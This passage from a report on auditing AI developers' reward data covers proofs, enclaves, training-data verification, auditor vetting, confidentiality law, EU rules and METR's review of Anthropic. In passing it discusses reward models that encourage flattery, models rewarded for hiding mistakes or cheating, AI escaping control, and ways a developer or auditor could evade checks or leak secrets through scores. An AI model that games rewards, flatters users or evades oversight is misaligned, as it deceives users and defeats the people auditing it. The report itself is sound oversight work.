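Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out proofs for a narrow question. A more serious difficulty is that these systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while developers normally run models with decimal arithmetic. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. A developer would have to show that the whole-number copy of its reward model gives nearly the same scores as the original, because a discrepancy of 0.1 could hide most of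 a bias of 0.12.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when no one wants to trust the hardware, and enclaves or spot checks for large volumes of data. For reward data, enclaves are also better when the auditor wants to reuse its questions.

### Did these files train the model?

A developer could make a valid commitment to a harmless preference dataset but train on another one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces tests to catch this. The tests require the developer to hand over the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

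The main test relies on the fact that a model fits data best just after training on it. For an example d and a checkpoint W, it calculates:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. In a reward model, it would be −ln P on a preference pair. If the average loss is 0.60 on pairs kept out of training and 0.50 on pairs the developer says it has just used, M is the difference, 0.10. If M is close to zero at that checkpoint, the developer may not have used those pairs.

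The developer must also derive the random order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer later substitutes a different dataset, the hash will give a different order, which will not match the pattern in the checkpoints. When a stretch of training looks suspicious, the auditor can rerun it and compare the results.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 and on public models with up to a billion weights. The new tests added only 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any repeated stretches of training. The tests detected transcripts stitched together from two training runs, and could detect when a developer had skipped even a small part of the data it reported.

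Extra data is harder to find, because an auditor cannot test examples that the developer has hidden. Repeating a stretch of training revealed added data when that data made up 5% of the total and came from a different source. But Choi and colleagues warn that their methods miss modest additions confined to a few stretches. A developer that hid 1,000 flattering rows among 100,000 might well go undetected.

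The method could in principle link a preference dataset to a reward model, or to a policy trained by DPO, since both learn from a fixed dataset. Nobody appears to have tried it on preference data. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates new answers during training, so it cannot show that a particular reward model was used to train the finished assistant. To check that, an auditor could rescore logged answers, as in a reading room, and the developer could make a cryptographic commitment to each day's logs so that it could not rewrite them later.

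The auditor in this scheme sees all the data and weights, which is what the developer wanted to avoid. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated computer that both sides trust, and an enclave could serve the same purpose.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would give a stronger guarantee. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes one that covers the dataset, the training settings and the final weights. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, treats scaling such proofs beyond toy training runs as unfinished work. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image network. Training a reward model on 100,000 pairs, 64 at a time, would take 1,563 steps, which would take about 16 days to prove at that pace. Each step of a large language model would take far longer.

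### How much the answers reveal

Enclaves and proofs do not protect information that the agreed output reveals. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that an audit program could simply print the training data, in which case the developer would presumably refuse to run it. A less obvious program could leak a grader prompt a few letters at a time by hiding the letters in score differences.

As in a reading room, the number of bits released limits how much such leaks can reveal. A mean difference between −10 and 10, reported to two decimal places, has 2,001 possible values, so it carries about 11 bits. A standard error between 0 and 1, reported to three places, carries about 10. Each test therefore releases at most 21 bits.

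| Material | Size in bits | Tests needed to extract all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One 80-character instruction | 640 | 31 |
| 12-kilobyte grader prompt | 96,000 | About 4,600 |
| 400-megabyte preference dataset | 3.2 billion | About 152 million |

Ordinary text compresses well, so a clever attacker might need only a fraction of these tests. The number of bits also doesn't measure their sensitivity, since a single yes or no could reveal whether a grader prompt mentions a particular customer. Even so, a developer that allowed 50 tests would release at most 1,050 bits, or about 131 characters. This limit is most useful when the auditor hides part of its code, because the list of approved functions stops hidden code from opening a network connection but not from encoding a secret in the permitted result.

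Repeated queries can also expose individual scores. Suppose an auditor gets the mean difference for 2,000 questions, then for the same questions without the last one. The auditor can multiply each mean by its number of questions and subtract to find the difference for the last question. If the enclave reports six decimal places, the result is accurate to about 0.002. If it reports two, rounding could make the result wrong by as much as 20 points, too much for it to be useful. Developers can protect individual scores by rounding and by refusing queries on sets of questions that overlap almost completely.

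### What a prepared test misses

The greatest weakness of these methods is that auditors must already know what they want to test. In the 2024 trial, researchers could see only mock versions of the model and data. A mock preference dataset contains invented rows, so it cannot reveal unexpected habits of the real raters.

Auditors using an enclave would have found the needless decimal places in the auditing game only if someone had thought to write a program to count them. The praise test has the same limitation. It could show that the reward model is biased towards its maker, but not that one contractor's raters caused the bias or that the same raters also rewarded answers that disparaged a regulator.

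An auditor could run a language model inside the enclave to read the data and report anything odd. But a 200-word free-text report could carry nearly 10,000 bits, enough to encode a page of a grader prompt. A developer that checked the report for secrets could also remove embarrassing findings. A fixed list of possible findings would leak less, but would again exclude anything the auditor had not foreseen.

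Combining an enclave with a reading room would avoid much of this problem. The developer would commit to the whole preference dataset, and the auditor would read 200 randomly chosen rows on site, checking each against the commitment. If several seemed to reward flattery, the auditor could write a test for it and run it in an enclave on all 100,000 rows. The sample would be too small to establish a slight bias, but it might suggest what to measure, and the auditor would see only 0.2% of the dataset.

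## Vetted auditors and legal duties of confidentiality

An auditor can remember a short grader prompt after leaving a reading room. Vetting helps a developer choose auditors who will keep such information confidential, and legal duties of confidentiality help it punish those who don't. Both can also give the developer influence over who audits it and what the public learns.

### What vetting can detect

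Vetting covers several checks that look for different things. The times below are rough.

| Check | What it can detect or prevent | Time needed | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and references | False qualifications, past dishonesty, criminal convictions | Days to weeks | People whose history is hard to verify |
| Conflict-of-interest declaration | Shares, consulting work, job negotiations | Days, plus any time needed to sell shares | Former employees of AI companies |
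| Bar on working for rivals | An auditor taking what they know to a competitor | Often a year or more after the audit | Specialists who advise several developers |
| Government clearance | Debts, foreign ties and other openings for pressure | Usually months | Many foreign nationals |

METR checks the backgrounds and references of people it hires, then trains each one individually, with mock questioning about sensitive subjects. It warns them about accidental leaks. For example, an employee who confirms that METR has no access to one company's model may reveal by elimination whose model it does have. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its answers.

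A background check reveals little about conflicts of interest that arise later. During METR's recent work at Anthropic, one team member had been discussing a job with the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this person declined an offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed all this, but a reader can't tell how much the prospect of a job affected anyone's judgement.

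Strict rules on auditors' financial interests would exclude many of the best-qualified people. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts hold shares in leading AI companies, and that former employees of private companies may struggle to sell theirs. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else disclose their holdings. People who recently left a developer could still do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

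Auditing firms also need to avoid depending on one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only five AI developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its fees from each client and exceed both limits. The limit for AI auditors may therefore have to be higher, or firms may need other work.

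California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a developer there would find it hard to keep an auditor from joining a rival. A developer can still forbid a former auditor to use its secrets. It could also ask the auditing firm not to assign the same person to a rival's audit for a year, which would limit the firm's staffing without stopping the auditor from changing jobs.

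Vetting mostly addresses deliberate leaks, which may be a small part of the risk. Suppose giving an auditor access raises the chance of a leak by 1 percentage point: 0.5 from hackers, 0.3 from carelessness and 0.2 from deliberate disclosure. If vetting screens out half the people who would leak deliberately, the added risk falls only to 0.9 points. A reading room that removed the hacking risk would alone lower it to 0.5. Government clearance is worth the months it takes if the files describe weapons, but it would do little to protect rubrics for clear writing.

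### Where the duty of confidentiality comes from

A trade secret remains protected when its owner discloses it under a duty of confidentiality, so the source of that duty mainly affects who can enforce it and how severely. The table gives American examples.

| Source | Whom it binds | Main penalty | Room for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever signs it | Damages, or a court order to stop | Whatever the contract allows, plus legal protection for whistleblowers |
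| Protective order | People who receive the material in a lawsuit | Punishment for contempt of court | A judge can change the order |
| Statute, such as the Trade Secrets Act | Federal employees | Dismissal, a fine and up to a year in prison | Disclosure that the law authorizes |
| Professional rule | Licensed lawyers or accountants | Suspension or loss of the licence | Lawyers may usually reveal a secret to prevent death or serious injury |

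Someone who steals a trade secret for a rival can also face up to ten years in prison under federal law, whether or not they signed a confidentiality agreement. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent than a claim for damages against a small non-profit.

AI auditors have no professional licence that could be taken away. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation scheme and an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's credentials. Losing them could matter more than a fine to someone whose whole career is auditing. Revocation would also avoid the problem in the Pickett case, where the defence's expert doubted that anyone would accept unlimited financial liability.

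Confidentiality duties need exceptions, or a company could use them to hide wrongdoing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An auditor who found that a developer had lied to a regulator about its training could therefore give the relevant rubric to an official, but not to a journalist.

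This exception would often be too narrow for reward data, because rewarding a model for flattery is usually legal. An auditor might learn that a developer knew its reward encouraged flattery and kept it anyway, yet have no violation to report. Europe's trade-secrets directive is broader because it also protects people who reveal "misconduct" or "wrongdoing" to serve the general public interest. An American audit contract could fill the gap by naming an official whom the auditor may tell about a serious danger, even if the developer has broken no law.

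### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets out a procedure for showing companies' confidential data to outsiders. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover AI developers as such, but a law on reward data could copy the procedure.

A researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which is often Ireland. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show they can protect the data, explain why the project needs it, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The regulator vets the researcher for that project only. If satisfied, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

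The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, for instance because access would create a serious security weakness or endanger trade secrets. Its request must suggest another way of providing access, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. According to the Act's preamble, a company's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data needed for the research.

Suppose a similar law covered AI developers and a researcher asked for 10,000 rubrics. To protect its secrets, the developer could offer to show 200 in a reading room, chosen at random by the researcher. If the researcher thought 200 were too few, the regulator would decide whether they were enough.

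In July 2025, the European Commission adopted a delegated act, a supplementary regulation, that sets out the details. It took effect on October 29. Under the act, researchers may request data that platforms would not normally show to outsiders, such as records of content moderation and tests of new features. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment.

The delegated act gives the regulator 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide whether to send a request. With the two 15-day periods, a contested application could take more than four and a half months before the platform supplies anything, and an AI developer might have replaced the model by then.

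In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which another paragraph of Article 40 covers. The case shows that a platform may resist access even when it has no trade secret to protect. It did not test how well regulators settle disputes over confidential files.

Article 40 also limits access to researchers affiliated with research organizations. A consultancy such as Accenture would not normally qualify, however skilled its staff. That restriction is reasonable in a law about research, but a law about audits would have to admit commercial firms and test their independence in some other way.

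### Whether the EU AI Act reaches reward data

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission its own powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the technical documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. The documentation must cover training methods, the main design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for". A developer could hardly explain what its model is optimised for without describing the rewards, although a description is much less useful to an auditor than the reward files themselves.

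The Commission could use its power to request additional information to obtain the files themselves. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must assess and reduce those risks. If the Commission suspected that training had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, the grader prompts and a sample of scores would help show whether the developer had dealt with the problem. The Commission would have to explain why it needed them, so it could not demand every rubric without a reason.

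Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when it has insufficient information or is investigating EU-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, "including source code". This is a weaker basis for obtaining reward data than Article 91, because a developer could argue that its reward model is a separate network from the model under evaluation and that its preference dataset is not source code. Most of that argument would not apply to a request under Article 91.

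Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets. They may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These duties would cover an outside expert appointed by the Commission. A developer would therefore get much of the protection it might write into its own confidentiality agreement, but it could not choose the auditor or edit the findings.

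### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most deep audits still depend on agreements between developers and auditors. METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what such an agreement can achieve, though it was not an audit of reward data. METR's summary of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from reinforcement learning but mentions no reward models, grader prompts, rubrics or preference datasets.

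METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They saw internal data on training, computing power and benchmark scores, read the company's forecasts, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

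METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. METR kept control of this conclusion, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information behind it.

| | What the public could read | What Anthropic redacted |
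|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| The future | METR's general view | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Readers could check part of the benchmark argument. METR reported that other reasonable choices of method gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. It also published scores for some unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that these scores matter because the public models alone could be consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress.

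To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic had redacted the evidence that METR found most persuasive, so readers could not check it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The agreement did let METR contradict the company. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

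Like the inspectors of Huawei's code, METR kept a company's secrets and still published an unwelcome finding. Outsiders learned only from METR that the private report was less confident than the public one.

### AVERI's levels of assurance

The AVERI-led paper *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and readers have more reason to trust the result.

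| Level | Length | Access to training material | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements about training | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Parts of the training data and samples of training logs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Training data, with detailed logs that cryptography protects | Several million dollars a year |
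| 4, very high | Continuous | The ability to inspect training data, plus records that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor mostly has to accept what the developer says. A level 2 audit can detect carelessness and selective reporting, and a level 3 audit can detect most attempts at concealment. Level 4 is for cases such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will try to cheat. AVERI and its co-authors recommend level 1 for all leading developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

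The level descriptions refer to training data in general and do not name reward models, grader prompts or rubrics. A preference dataset is clearly training data, so a level 2 auditor could expect to see some of it. It is less clear whether a grader prompt counts, because it is used to score the model's answers and is not necessarily part of the data. At level 3 the distinction hardly matters, because the auditor may examine any system, process or decision.

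A level 2 audit that included 200 preference rows might miss a slight flattery bias that takes thousands of rows to detect. To be useful for reward data, the definition of the level would have to specify which materials the auditor can see, how many of them, and whether the auditor can run the grader.

METR's work at Anthropic matched level 2 in its length, internal documents and interviews, but not in its access to models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A level 2 audit should try to avoid such a gap.

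### Whether secrecy makes auditors less independent

Critics of confidential audits worry more about auditors becoming too careful than about forged results. An auditor that depends on a developer for access has a reason not to annoy it, even without a threat. METR has been unusually open about this, and admitted in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

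The effect was already visible in METR's earlier study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that its need for good relationships led it to set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each of these choices can be sensible on its own, but an auditor that didn't need to be invited back might have made some of them differently.

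METR also let each company leave that study, without any public announcement, at any time before it approved the use of its private information. All four stayed, but the option could distort the results of a larger programme. Suppose audits of 20 developers find serious faults at four. If two of those four quietly withdraw, the public sees serious faults at two of 18 developers, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%.

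Secrecy rules also limit what the best-informed people can say in public. METR asks its staff not to use private information when commenting on developers outside official publications. This protects the developers' secrets, but a researcher who knows from private information that a company's public claim is misleading cannot say so in an interview.

Narrow vetting makes the problem worse if the developer does it. A company could reject a known critic as a security risk without having to prove it. If the remaining experts are former or aspiring employees, they may share the company's assumptions about which rewards are harmless. Article 40 largely avoids this by having a regulator vet the researchers. A developer could still object to a particular auditor, but it would have to give a reason.

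Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditing works well when people agree on how to measure something, but that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. If auditors have to rely on judgement, outsiders need the evidence to judge the auditors. The same applies to reward data, because no standard specifies how much flattery a reward model may encourage. A verdict of "acceptable" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether raters preferred flattery 53% or 80% of the time.

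Cotra's objection is a strong reason to publish more findings, but a weaker one to publish the files. A reader can learn that raters chose the more flattering answer in 53% of 8,000 pairs without seeing any of them. An audit agreement could let the developer redact a rubric's wording or a customer's name, but not the direction or size of a bias. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information was far broader.

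Someone other than the developer also has to settle disputes about redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests independent mediation. It adds that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. A developer that refused to show its graders for coding tasks could then expect the report to say that the auditor could not rule out rewards for cheating.

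A public note that the developer has withheld something is easier to arrange and already common. In its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, writing for the METR team, listed three kinds of material that METR had removed, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of them affected the conclusions.

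Readers learn almost nothing from a redaction note that reads "some details removed". METR's November table of what it could and could not discuss is more useful because it shows which parts of the argument rest on hidden evidence. In the four-company study, by contrast, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some redactions are also hard to describe in a note without revealing the secret, as METR found with some of Anthropic's.

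A second vetted reader can check whether the redactions were justified. METR has done this for reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the full drafts. METR (2026) did the same kind of review for a report on Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the redactions on four criteria, including their scope.

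An auditor who reviews a developer's redactions must also be able to examine evidence that the report leaves out. Otherwise, a developer could pass the review by leaving sensitive facts out of the report. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had no specific redactions for METR to review, but it relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that it only summarized. METR did not assess whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

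Nobody outside the two organizations appears to have filled this role for METR's November assessment. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the withheld material, and Anthropic refused. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. At AVERI's level 3, an oversight body would automatically receive every unredacted report, so access would not depend on the developer's goodwill or a political dispute.

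A second reader adds another chance of a leak, but would need only the full report and the evidence behind the disputed redactions. For an audit of 10,000 rubrics, that might be 20 rubrics and a few pages of statistics.
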